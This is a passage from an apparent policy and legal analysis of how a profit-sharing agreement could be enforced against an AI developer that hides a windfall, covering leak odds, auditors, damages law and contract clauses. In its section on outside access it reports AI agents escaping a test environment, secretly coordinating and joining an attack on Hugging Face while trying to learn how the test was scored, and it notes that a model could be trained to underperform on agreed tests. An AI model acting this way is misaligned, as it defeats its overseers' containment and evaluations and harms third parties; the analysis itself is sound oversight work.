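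The payments are also unpredictable. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives totals of $600 million for 2023 and $255 million for 2024. The 2025 total was a tenth of the 2023 figure. The SEC then denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. By 10 August it had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people, though Whistleblower Network News found large differences between the awards.

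These figures show that rewards can bring in useful information. But they don't measure how much fraud went unreported, so they are little help in estimating how likely a particular breach is to be discovered.

A Larkfield employee might be able to use the SEC's programme if the company is listed and has hidden the affiliate's income from its investors. But the money from any sanctions would go to the government or to those investors, so the beneficiary would gain only the information.

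The False Claims Act, another American law, could do more if the beneficiary is a federal body such as a US public wealth fund. It lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, and it covers anyone who knowingly hides a debt to the government. Whistleblowers used it in the federal oil-royalty cases that were settled around 2000. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, which makes F in the deterrence condition twice the debt. A one-in-three chance of detection and collection is then enough to deter a breach.

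A private beneficiary can write its own reward for insiders into the agreement, and a small percentage would be enough. Suppose an employee owns $50 million of Larkfield shares. Paying $20 billion a year would take about 7% of Larkfield's profits, so the employee's shares might lose about $3.3 million, or more if there is a penalty. A reward of 0.1% of one year's debt would be $20 million, which could cover that loss and also make up for a damaged career.

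Large rewards invite false accusations, so Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report. If the reward is a percentage of the debt, an informant also has a reason to wait while the debt grows. The agreement could prevent this by basing the reward on the first year's debt and reducing it for each month the informant stayed silent.

### How likely a secret is to leak

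If each of N insiders has a chance p of disclosing the secret in any month, independently of the others, the chance of at least one disclosure within m months is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × m).

If p is 0.1%, the chance of a leak within a year is 99.8% with 500 insiders and 45% with 50. The table also covers a smaller group and two other rates. All three rates are invented, because nobody has measured how often employees at AI companies disclose such a secret.

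| Number of insiders | 0.01% a month each | 0.1% a month each | 1% a month each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 1% | 11% | 70% |

A tenfold rise in each insider's willingness to talk has about the same effect as a tenfold rise in the number of insiders. Larkfield controls how many people know, but the verifier can use rewards, safe interviews and protection from dismissal to influence how willing they are to talk.

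Large AI projects have involved enough people to make secrecy difficult. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's first Gemini models. These lists leave out many others, such as data centre staff. But someone who prepared training data may never learn what the finished model can do, and probably knows nothing about where the profits go.

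The formula overstates the chance of a leak because insiders don't decide independently. They may all own shares, believe in the project or fear the same executive. If there is a 50% chance that Larkfield has found a group in which nobody would ever talk, the chance of a leak can't exceed 50%, even with 500 insiders.

A leak may also be too vague for the beneficiary to prove the breach and collect. Suppose half of all leaks are specific enough. On Larkfield's $20 billion debt, with p at 0.1%, the extra loss F needed for deterrence is about $20 billion if 500 people know, $69 billion if 50 know and $334 billion if only 10 do. A small conspiracy is therefore very hard to deter unless the verifier has other ways to find it.

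### When machines replace the witnesses

If AI systems do the work of most researchers, fewer people have to know what the best model can do, so a small group could end up keeping that secret without anyone having planned it.

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

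The company produced these figures itself, and it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads, and a supervisor can be a witness. Neither figure measures how many people know about a project, and an engineer who now reviews code instead of writing it may know as much as before.

Suppose, as a rough upper estimate, that automating 26% of the work removes 26% of the insiders. A group of 500 becomes 370. If each insider has a 0.1% chance of leaking each month, the chance of at least one leak in a year falls only from 99.8% to 98.8%. If automation later removes 90% of the original 500, 50 remain and the chance is 45%. Automation would therefore weaken this kind of detection mostly in the later stages, when the systems are also most likely to earn a windfall.

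Security measures can have the same effect. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies limit access to their most advanced internal systems to people who need it, and perhaps require security clearance. This is sensible protection against theft, but it leaves fewer people who have seen the systems and could report on them. The agreement could let Larkfield restrict access as tightly as it likes, provided the verifier's evaluator always has access.

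Baker and colleagues mention training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The developer could remove that behaviour, but the people who removed it could talk about it. It would be simpler to require Larkfield to keep the instructions it gives its AI systems and the records of their work. An AI system that books payments for an affiliate works from instructions that Larkfield can store, whereas people often settle sensitive matters in conversation. The agreement should treat missing records as a breach.

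### Outside access in practice

In July 2026, an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, led to an unusually detailed outside investigation of unreleased AI. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own system had escaped from a test environment. The system used two OpenAI models, including an advanced internal prototype.

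On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation. METR found that about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI published their own reports the same day.

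The METR report shows that outsiders can learn much more from a system's messages and reasoning than from its chip use. A chip log might have shown 1,200 agents at work, but not that they were cooperating or why. However, the investigation came after a victim had raised the alarm, and the reports appeared 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. If Larkfield secretly earns money through an affiliate, no victim will have a breach to report, so an outsider has to be in place before it happens.

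In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies host evaluators from outside organisations. Anthropic committed to doing so whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman pledged the same month that OpenAI would match the commitment.

An evaluator who works at Larkfield could test a private model soon after engineers begin to use it, and would hear from colleagues if they all preferred a model that wasn't on the declared list. But the September pledges are about safety and the pace of development, so a safety evaluator might see the affiliate's trading system, find it harmless and have no reason to mention it. The sharing agreement should therefore require the evaluator to report valuable capabilities as well as dangerous ones, and to pass questions about money to the financial auditor.

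The White House accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, also calls for an external auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce the accord, so a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can replace the auditor or withdraw.

Binding audit duties are further away, and the one in Illinois starts in 2028. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. A full year at the maximum penalty would total $365 million, less than 2% of what Larkfield would save by hiding its windfall. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, which might include the Illinois duty.

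The new Congress may consider audits again in January 2027, when Democrats gain majorities in both houses. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support for frontier safety rules in both parties but describes the timing as uncertain because a Republican president remains in office. A sharing agreement signed before Congress acts needs its own auditor.

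### Who pays, who chooses and what they may publish

An auditor whom Larkfield hires and can dismiss has a reason to overlook problems. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan measured this effect in a field experiment, published in 2013, with auditors who checked factories for pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and their factories cut their pollution.

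The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than the value of an AI model. Still, all the changes are practical for a sharing agreement. Larkfield can pay a fixed yearly sum into a fund that it doesn't control. The beneficiary or an arbitrator can choose the auditor and the evaluators from a list that both sides accepted at signing. A second firm can repeat part of the work each year.

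Finance has a related arrangement in the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that supervises American brokers and is funded largely by their fees. Lau and colleagues cite Bloomberg reporting that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a similar body to vet AI models. A body funded by many developers would depend less on any single company, but it might still become too close to the industry as a whole, especially if the companies chose its board.

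Resident evaluators face more personal pressures, because they eat lunch with the engineers they assess and may hope to work for Larkfield one day. Fixed terms of two or three years would help, as would a ban on taking a job or shares from Larkfield for some time afterwards. Larkfield should be able to remove an evaluator only if it persuades the arbitrator that the person has leaked secrets or behaved badly.

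Larkfield has more legitimate reasons to control publication than any other part of the evaluation, but that control would also be its easiest way to bury a finding. Larkfield could have ten business days to ask for trade secrets to be removed from the evaluator's report, while the evaluator keeps the final say over the conclusions. The verifier should receive the full version, as with Larkfield's own reports.

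Each quarter the evaluator should also publish short answers to the same three questions: whether Larkfield gave it access to every model in internal use, which requests Larkfield refused, and whether any model has met the trigger. If Larkfield is publicly traded, the last answer could move its share price, so the evaluator should release the answers to everyone at once. Because the questions stay the same, readers will notice a missing answer if Larkfield pressures the evaluator to leave one out.

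## Proving a breach and collecting what is owed

Even if the evaluator reports that Larkfield has met the trigger, Larkfield can refuse to pay. The beneficiary then has to persuade a court or arbitrator that Larkfield broke the agreement and that the breach cost a particular sum, and find assets to collect from. English law illustrates most of the difficulties. American law follows similar principles, but Delaware, where OpenAI, Anthropic and many other large companies are incorporated, is more favorable to the beneficiary on several points.

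### What a court awards for a broken promise

English and American courts usually respond to a breach of contract with expectation damages, the sum that puts the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. They don't add a punishment, even for a deliberate breach. The economic argument for this rule is that a party should be free to break a contract if it can pay the other side's whole loss and still gain, because then nobody is worse off. That argument assumes the victim discovers the breach and gets paid in full, and a developer that hides a windfall hopes to prevent this.

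In rare cases, a court orders whoever broke a contract to hand over the profit from the breach instead of compensating the other side for its loss. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, did so in 2000 against George Blake, a spy whose memoirs broke his promise of secrecy. A beneficiary could ask for the same remedy but couldn't rely on getting it.

The beneficiary is in the strongest position when the money is already due. If it can prove that Larkfield earned $300 billion last year, the formula sets the debt at $20 billion, and the judge doesn't have to forecast anything. If Larkfield instead sells its most promising research unit before the unit has earned anything, the beneficiary has lost only a chance of future payments, and the judge has to estimate what that chance was worth.

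An English court compensates a loss only if both sides could have seen, when they signed, that a breach was not unlikely to cause it. Where the loss depends on what would otherwise have happened, the judge estimates the chances but ignores any that amount to "remote speculation." A payment of $20 billion a year forever is worth $200 billion at a 10% discount rate. If the judge accepts that the unit had an 80% chance of producing the windfall, damages are $160 billion. At 5% they are $10 billion, and if the judge considers the windfall speculative, they are zero. A judge might take that view because the claim that one company is about to earn a noticeable share of the world's income may sound absurd before it happens.

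A late trial can make damages less speculative. In *The Golden Victory* (2007), the House of Lords reduced the damages for a broken ship charter because a war that began after the breach would have let the charterer cancel anyway. By the same reasoning, a court could take into account a windfall that arrived after the breach but before the trial.

Delaware's courts are more willing to award damages when the size of the loss is uncertain. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2015), the state's Supreme Court upheld $113 million in damages for a lost licence to a smallpox drug, although nobody knew at the time of the breach whether the drug would win approval or sell. The injured party had to prove with reasonable certainty that it had lost something. The court could then estimate the amount, using evidence from after the breach, and resolve doubts against a party that had deliberately broken the contract.

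### When the developer holds the evidence

The beneficiary must show that its account is more likely than not to be true, but Larkfield holds nearly all the evidence. If the beneficiary alleges bad faith, it must also prove what Larkfield's managers knew, and they may have discussed the plan only in private.

Once a lawsuit is under way, a court can order Larkfield to hand over documents, but it may dismiss a suit based only on suspicion before that stage. A beneficiary who owns shares can also use Delaware law, which lets shareholders inspect certain company records if they have a credible basis to suspect wrongdoing. Since 2025, those records have mostly been limited to formal documents such as board minutes, which may not mention the affiliate.

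Courts can also draw conclusions from a refusal to produce evidence. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith didn't produce them at the trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. A judge might make a similar assumption about a model that Larkfield refuses to produce, but doesn't have to, so the agreement should state the assumption.

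### When a court will order the developer to perform

A court can sometimes order specific performance, which requires a party to do what it promised. The beneficiary would want this if Larkfield had promised shares or access to its models.

English judges won't order a promise to be performed for someone who gave nothing in return for it. A deed, a formal document that makes even a gift promise binding, lets that person claim damages but not performance. Judges also tend to refuse if damages would be an adequate substitute, as they seem to be when the promise was to pay money. But they can make exceptions, as in *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), where the House of Lords ordered a man to pay his uncle's widow a pension that he had promised in return for the uncle's coal business.

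The hardest case is a sale to an outsider who acts in good faith, because a court won't order Larkfield to break that contract. Suppose Larkfield's main shareholder privately believes that one unit has an 80% chance of producing a windfall. Larkfield sells the unit to a company that never signed the agreement, takes that company's shares as payment, and distributes them to Larkfield's shareholders as a dividend. Those shareholders keep their part of the windfall, although O'Keefe and colleagues expected shareholders to lose from a sale at too low a price. To undo the deal, the beneficiary would have to prove what the unit was worth and that both Larkfield and the buyer knew or should have known it.

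A sham buyer is easier to deal with. In *Jones v Lipman* (1962), a man who had agreed to sell his house transferred it to a company he controlled, and an English court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. A court might treat an affiliate owned by Larkfield's founders the same way.

Both countries also let creditors challenge transfers that put assets out of their reach. American statutes, including Delaware's, count anyone with a contingent or disputed right to payment as a creditor, which helps a beneficiary that has not yet proved its claim. But a buyer that paid a fair price in good faith can generally keep what it bought, and outsiders can't easily judge a fair price for a technology whose value Larkfield concealed.

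### Stronger terms and where they may fail

Some of these problems have partial solutions that the parties can write into the contract.

**Expert determination.** Named experts in AI, economics and law could decide how large the beneficiary's loss is, and English courts rarely overturn such decisions. Microsoft and OpenAI chose a broadly similar panel to verify AGI. But Larkfield would want sceptics on the panel, and would have even more reason to insist on them if the parties waited for a dispute before choosing the experts. If the parties choose them at signing, the experts' knowledge may be out of date ten years later. Delaware courts distinguish an expert who settles particular facts from an arbitrator who decides a whole dispute, so the parties should specify in the agreement which they want.

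The contract could include an agreed statement that a windfall is not remote speculation, and forbid either side to argue otherwise. English courts hold parties to agreed statements, mostly those in which a customer confirms that it did not rely on the seller's advice, but they might not extend the idea this far. A judge might also see the statement as a disguised penalty, because it could lead to damages of many billions for the loss of a windfall that would probably never have arrived. That objection isn't decisive, because the statement doesn't set the amount of damages and the judge would still estimate the chance of a windfall.

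**Penalties.** The rule against penalties matters more for F, the extra loss that deters a breach. An English court won't enforce a term that burdens the party in breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest. The UK Supreme Court set this test in *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), but it upheld a term that could cost the seller of a business about $44 million, partly because both sides had bargained with skilled lawyers. Delaware courts ask whether the loss was hard to estimate at signing and whether the agreed sum was reasonable. If Larkfield owes $20 billion and has a 30% chance of being caught and made to pay, F must be about $47 billion to deter a breach. A clause that just added $47 billion to the bill would be at serious risk of being unenforceable in either place.

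A drafter could instead set a high rate and discount it for compliance. Larkfield might owe 25% of its profits above $100 billion, falling to 10% in any year when it gives the verifier full access and accurate reports. The rule against penalties covers sums that fall due because of a breach, whereas Larkfield would owe the 25% by default. A court could still decide that the higher rate is in substance a penalty, whatever the contract calls it. But in *Cantor Fitzgerald v. Ainslie* (2024), Delaware's Supreme Court let a partnership withhold money from former partners who joined competitors, because not competing was a condition of payment. With these rates, Larkfield would risk a $50 billion bill to save $20 billion, so a 40% chance of detection and collection would deter it.

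According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, an online study of how the Windfall Clause would fare in English courts, the promise is easy to make binding. The beneficiary can give something in exchange, the parties can sign a deed, or both. An exchange protects the beneficiary better, because a deed alone doesn't make specific performance (a court order to carry out the promise) available. The beneficiary might promise to keep Larkfield's secrets and to spend the money on agreed purposes. A token payment of one dollar is less safe, since American courts may treat it as a pretence and an English judge may refuse to order specific performance in return for it.

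English courts treat shares in a private company as unique and will order a company to hand them over. A beneficiary can buy listed shares on the market, so for those a judge may award only money. To avoid this, Larkfield would have to create a special class of share that nobody else can sell. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that this may be impossible in practice if the company's constitution doesn't permit it and the shareholders won't change it, so Larkfield should make any needed change before signing. Delaware's Court of Chancery is more willing to order a company to do what it promised. It usually respects a term in which both sides agree that money would be an inadequate remedy, whereas an English judge is unlikely to feel bound by one.

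O'Keefe and colleagues rely partly on the duty of good faith that American law reads into every contract, but English law rarely implies one. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, lower courts now read a written duty of good faith as requiring honesty, open dealing and loyalty to the contract's purpose, but the Court of Appeal interpreted one very narrowly. The American duty is limited too, because Delaware judges use it only to fill gaps that the parties could not have foreseen. Under either law, the contract should state its purpose, say what good faith requires in a sale or licence, and prohibit specific acts outright, such as secret transfers, so that the beneficiary can prove a breach without proving anyone's motives.

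### A $10 million contract against a $10 trillion incentive

A determined developer may find a way around all of these terms. Suppose the drafters have a budget of $10 million, which is very large for a single contract, and the developer could later gain $10 trillion a year by escaping it. One year's gain would be a million times the drafting budget, so the developer would have reason to spend far more looking for a loophole than the drafters spent trying to prevent one. It could also search after the windfall arrives, perhaps under new managers, while the drafters had to guess in advance what the company would look like.

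No court case seems to have tested a contract under such conditions. The 1998 settlement between American states and tobacco companies was worth $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. A side outspent a million to one at that scale would have spent about $8,000. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, McDonald's reportedly spent several million pounds against two campaigners who defended themselves with about £30,000, a ratio below 1,000 to one. The campaigners lost much of the case, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made their trial unfair.

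The $10 trillion figure is too high for the Windfall Clause as O'Keefe and colleagues designed it. With gross world product at $100 trillion, a firm with $11 trillion in profits would owe about $2.3 trillion under their illustrative rates, so it would never pay more than that to escape the obligation. The imbalance is still large, because Larkfield's $20 billion is 2,000 times a $10 million drafting budget, or 20,000 times if Larkfield expects to owe the same amount forever.

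Legal spending probably has diminishing returns in a trial over a clear debt. After a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars won't change the facts or the judge. Extra money may help more in the years before a trial, when the company can rearrange subsidiaries, move its headquarters or lobby for a change in the law. Large companies have reduced their taxes in such ways for decades, even though governments can rewrite the rules every year. A developer with a very capable secret model could also use it to look for loopholes.

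The beneficiary may have the money to enforce the agreement. A world with trillion-dollar windfalls would probably have richer governments, and some might pay for enforcement, though they might also have other priorities. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend a small number of recipients, because a fund that expects $20 billion a year has more reason to pay for a lawsuit than any of millions of people who each expect a few dollars.

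Some tools from commercial lending would reduce the imbalance further:

- A fee-shifting clause makes the developer pay the beneficiary's legal costs.
- Loan contracts often contain covenants, which are continuing promises about how the borrower behaves. Here they could fix the accounting rules, stop the developer from moving its headquarters, and make it cover losses that its breaches cause.
- The right to payment could be a security that investors can buy and sell. Its holders would include professionals who know how to pursue an unwilling debtor.

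Investors already trade securities of the last kind. When Bristol-Myers Squibb bought the drug company Celgene in 2019, Celgene's shareholders received rights that would pay about $6.4 billion in total if three drugs won approval by set dates. One approval came 36 days late, so the rights became worthless. A trustee for the holders sued, alleging that Bristol-Myers Squibb had not made the effort it promised. Investors were willing to sue over a suspected hidden breach, but a judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the holders had not properly appointed the trustee.

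If the fund sells its rights while Larkfield's model is still secret, the buyers will collect the windfall instead of the public. The fund could sell a tenth of its rights, enough to bring in watchful investors, and keep the rest.

*England & Wales & Windfalls* notes that if AI companies publicise their commitments and urge rivals to sign, Britain's competition authority might treat this as coordination, which would make the agreements void. The paper describes this as unlikely, but a company that owed billions would have a reason to argue that its agreement was void. The signatories could ask the authority for an opinion beforehand.

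### Clauses that answer concealment

The wording below is for Larkfield's agreement. The figures are illustrative, and lawyers would need to adapt the text to the country whose law applies.

| Clause | Plain wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Refused access | If Larkfield fails for five business days to provide a model, record, site or employee that the verifier has requested in writing, the trigger counts as met from the date of the request until Larkfield proves otherwise. | The verifier has to know what to ask for. |
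| Agreed tests | The verifier runs the listed tests on every model in internal use. A model that passes has reached the agreed capability, whatever Larkfield says about its value. An independent panel updates the tests each year. | Larkfield may train a model to perform badly on the tests. |
| Escrow | Larkfield deposits 4% of its shares with an independent agent at signing. The agent releases shares worth the sum owed within ten business days of the panel's decision. Any appeal comes afterwards. | The shares lose value if Larkfield moves its profits elsewhere. |
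| Transfers | Nobody may receive a model, an exclusive licence, a research team or chips from Larkfield before signing this agreement. The beneficiary holds a registered claim on Larkfield's models as security. | Larkfield's lenders will want the same security and may ask to be paid first. |
| Arrears | Larkfield pays everything due since it met the trigger, with compound interest at 10% or the return it earned on its own capital, whichever is higher. | A court may refuse to enforce a very high rate. |
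| Time limit | The beneficiary may sue within 20 years of a breach. | Not every country lets the parties choose such a long period. |
| Costs | Larkfield fills a legal fund at signing, and the beneficiary may draw on it. If the panel finds a breach, Larkfield refills the fund. | An unfounded claim would also use up the fund. |

The presumption in the first clause should be open to challenge. A court is more likely to accept a rule about who must prove what than one that makes Larkfield pay $20 billion for a late document.

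Registration is the best protection against a sale to an honest buyer. In the United States, a lender that takes an asset as security files a public notice, and its claim normally follows the asset to whoever buys it. A company that bought Larkfield's best model could not then escape the claim by saying it had never heard of the agreement. Ordinary customers with a non-exclusive licence would be safe from the claim. Patents and registered copyrights may need separate filings.

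The agreement should have a clause on the time limit for suing, because a late claim can fail even if there was a breach. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, sued it in 2024, claiming that its leaders had broken a promise to run it as a charity. In May 2026, the jury found that he had missed the three-year limit (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*) because he had known of the conduct as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The judge adopted the verdict, so the court never ruled on whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Musk said he would appeal.

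Many courts extend the deadline for suing when one side has hidden its breach, but the parties may then argue for years about when the other side should have noticed. Delaware normally allows three years to bring a contract claim, but the parties to a written contract worth at least $100,000 can agree on a period of up to 20 years.

### From first suspicion to payment

Suppose Larkfield has agreed to these clauses and to the 25% rate with the discount to 10%. For two years, it has run its best model for an affiliate that its founders own. Each year it has reported profits of $100 billion instead of $300 billion, and it has paid nothing.

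The verifier finds that last quarter's inference records don't account for 9 trillion tokens and asks who received them. Larkfield replies that the answer is a trade secret. The clause on refused access makes no exception for trade secrets, so the trigger counts as met after five business days.

Larkfield could still rebut the presumption by handing over records showing that the tokens came from a large internal test. The beneficiary would then have lost a few weeks and some legal costs.

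In this case, an accountant in a protected interview tells the verifier about monthly payments to an unfamiliar company. The beneficiary asks a court to freeze that company's assets and any further transfers from Larkfield. The verifier obtains the company's model file, whose hash matches that of Larkfield's best model. About ten weeks after the first request, the expert panel finds that the company made a profit of $200 billion in each of the two years and that the agreement counts those profits as Larkfield's.

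If the payments fell due two years and one year before the panel's decision, the bill is as follows.

| | At the honest rate of 10% | At the full rate of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| First year's payment | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Second year's payment | $20 billion | $50 billion |
| Interest at 10% a year | $6.2 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Total | $46.2 billion | $115.5 billion |

Larkfield lost the discount by sending false reports, so it owes $115.5 billion. The escrow agent releases the deposited shares within ten business days. They are worth $20 billion if the market still values Larkfield at $500 billion.

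The other $95.5 billion is harder to collect. Larkfield has its declared profits unless it has spent them. If it doesn't pay, the beneficiary can enforce its registered claim on the model. The affiliate may have sent its money abroad. An arbitration award is often easier to collect in another country than a court judgment, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing awards. But the affiliate never signed the agreement, so it will argue that the arbitrators had no power over it. The beneficiary would have to show that the affiliate was merely a cover for Larkfield. If it can't show this, and Larkfield has little cash left, the beneficiary may collect only the escrowed shares and the proceeds from the model.

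### Who may sue

The beneficiary can follow these steps only if it has standing, the right to sue. OpenAI's founding as a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity doesn't entitle every human to sue it. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held there.

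A public official can choose not to act. In April 2025, California's attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, saying that Musk had not shown how it would benefit the public and seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself. TechRider's *Procurorul general din California refuză să se alăture procesului intentat de Musk*, which relays a Reuters report, adds that the office remained involved as the state's supervisor of nonprofits. The attorney general may well have been right about Musk, but a beneficiary with no right to sue depends on an elected official sharing its view of a case.

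Officials have stronger powers of investigation than a private fund, but these powers also have limits. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. No court has ruled on these claims. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to do so. Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Delaware has also served a subpoena on OpenAI.

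California based its case on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on its 2025 agreement with OpenAI. It wants penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, court-ordered changes, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a state with subpoena powers has to go to court over missing information, a private beneficiary should not expect to get it just by asking, so it needs the presumption for refused access.

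A sharing agreement should name one beneficiary with an independent board and its own lawyers. It should also name a substitute, such as an attorney general or a second charity, that could sue if the beneficiary does nothing for 90 days after the verifier reports a breach. Otherwise, Larkfield could avoid a lawsuit by winning over a few members of one board.

Anthropic's planned fund would fail this test, because Anthropic owns the fund and controls the people who would have to approve a lawsuit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue such a company for neglecting its public purpose. Sultan and Shah report that Anthropic plans to publish its progress toward its mission, but a member of the public who is dissatisfied with the report has no legal claim.

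### Who may change the terms

A developer that expects a windfall may find it easier to change the agreement than to break it. OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 shows how a developer can do this legally, under the scrutiny of two attorneys general.

Under the old structure, OpenAI's nonprofit had a right to all profits above the caps on investors' returns, along with a stake of about 2%. It exchanged these for a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the change, points out that OpenAI disclosed neither the details of the caps nor the number of shares in the warrant. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the exchange was fair.

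The value placed on the nonprofit's 26% stake implies that OpenAI was worth roughly $500 billion. If that grew tenfold to $5 trillion, the stake would be worth $1.3 trillion, leaving aside the warrant and any new shares. Under the old terms, the nonprofit would have received more than this if investors' capped claims totaled less than $3.7 trillion. The new terms pay the nonprofit far more if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but the old terms may have been worth much more in an extreme windfall, which is the case the caps existed for.

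The nonprofit's board had to approve the exchange, and the attorneys general agreed not to object in return for conditions that a sharing agreement could copy. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's business can't change its mission or sell material assets without the nonprofit's written approval. The nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of mission or control. The notice counts only once it contains all the material facts, and the nonprofit pays for the experts who review it. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing.

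These conditions depend on a special class of shares that gives the nonprofit the right to appoint the company's directors. A law professor quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions* had already explained that this is more stable than holding a majority of ordinary shares, because issuing new shares can dilute a majority. But the memorandum would not clearly cover the methods Larkfield favours. A cheap licence to an affiliate isn't obviously a sale of material assets, and the state's right to notice doesn't cover asset sales as such.

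The right to refuse consent also gives little protection if the same people sit on both boards. Nine of the 11 directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of the business, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring. Of the two who don't, the second, Paul Christiano, joined about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second. His appointment met the condition, but the other nine still owe duties to the company when they decide whether the nonprofit should approve a change the company wants.

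Anthropic's pause pledge had even less protection. The company had promised in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. It could make the change alone because no outsider was a party to the policy. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company may achieve little if its rivals continue, but it dropped the promise when competition made it harder to keep.

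Even an independent beneficiary can make a bad bargain if the developer knows more. Suppose Larkfield's best model has made a windfall certain, but outsiders still put the chance at 5%. The beneficiary would then value its claim at $10 billion, when the payments are really worth $200 billion. If Larkfield offered $30 billion in cash to cancel the claim, an honest and careful board might accept at once.

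Larkfield's agreement should therefore allow changes only with the beneficiary's written consent. Nobody who holds a position or shares at Larkfield should sit on the beneficiary's board. Before any change, Larkfield should have to give 60 days' public notice, let the verifier test all its models, and sign a statement that it has disclosed everything that affects the value of the claim. If the statement proves false, or if a windfall arrives within five years of the change, the old terms should apply again and the beneficiary should deduct the $30 billion from what Larkfield owes.

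## When the secretive developer is a state or is protected by one

Larkfield's agreement relies on a court being able to make the company disclose its financial records. A government can prevent this by classifying the company's work, buying all of that work or taking over the project. The beneficiary then depends on a state that may want the agreement to fail.

### What a government can put out of reach

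Suppose the US government decides that Larkfield's best model is a military asset. It classifies the model and hires Larkfield to run it for the armed forces, which brings the company $200 billion a year in profit. Larkfield still owes $20 billion on paper, but the beneficiary loses most of its ways to enforce the debt.

The verifier's staff can't examine the model without security clearances, which the government may refuse. An engineer who tells them what the model can do may be committing a crime. American law lets employees take classified complaints to an inspector general or the intelligence committees of Congress, but not to a private verifier. Larkfield's promise to release its staff from confidentiality doesn't change this, because a company can't waive the government's secrecy rules.

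The accounts may become unreliable too. American securities law allows the head of a national security agency, with the president's authority, to excuse a company in writing from keeping accurate books on a secret matter. If the government uses the Defense Production Act to order Larkfield to serve it first, the company also gains a defence against claims for damages caused by obeying.

A lawsuit may fail before a court decides whether the money is owed. In 1876, the US Supreme Court rejected a claim for unpaid wages by the estate of a spy whom President Lincoln had hired, because a trial would have exposed the secret contract. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies said their stealth aircraft had failed because the government withheld what it knew about stealth technology. The courts couldn't test this claim without revealing secrets, so the Supreme Court left both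 sides where they had stood before the lawsuit. If a court did the same in Larkfield's case, the beneficiary would receive no payment.

If a foreign state runs the project, it can claim sovereign immunity when the beneficiary sues, because one country's courts generally don't try another state. American and British law make exceptions for commercial activity and for states that have waived their immunity, but seizing a government's property is harder than winning a judgment against it. An agreement with a state developer should therefore include a waiver that covers both lawsuits and the seizure of named assets abroad.

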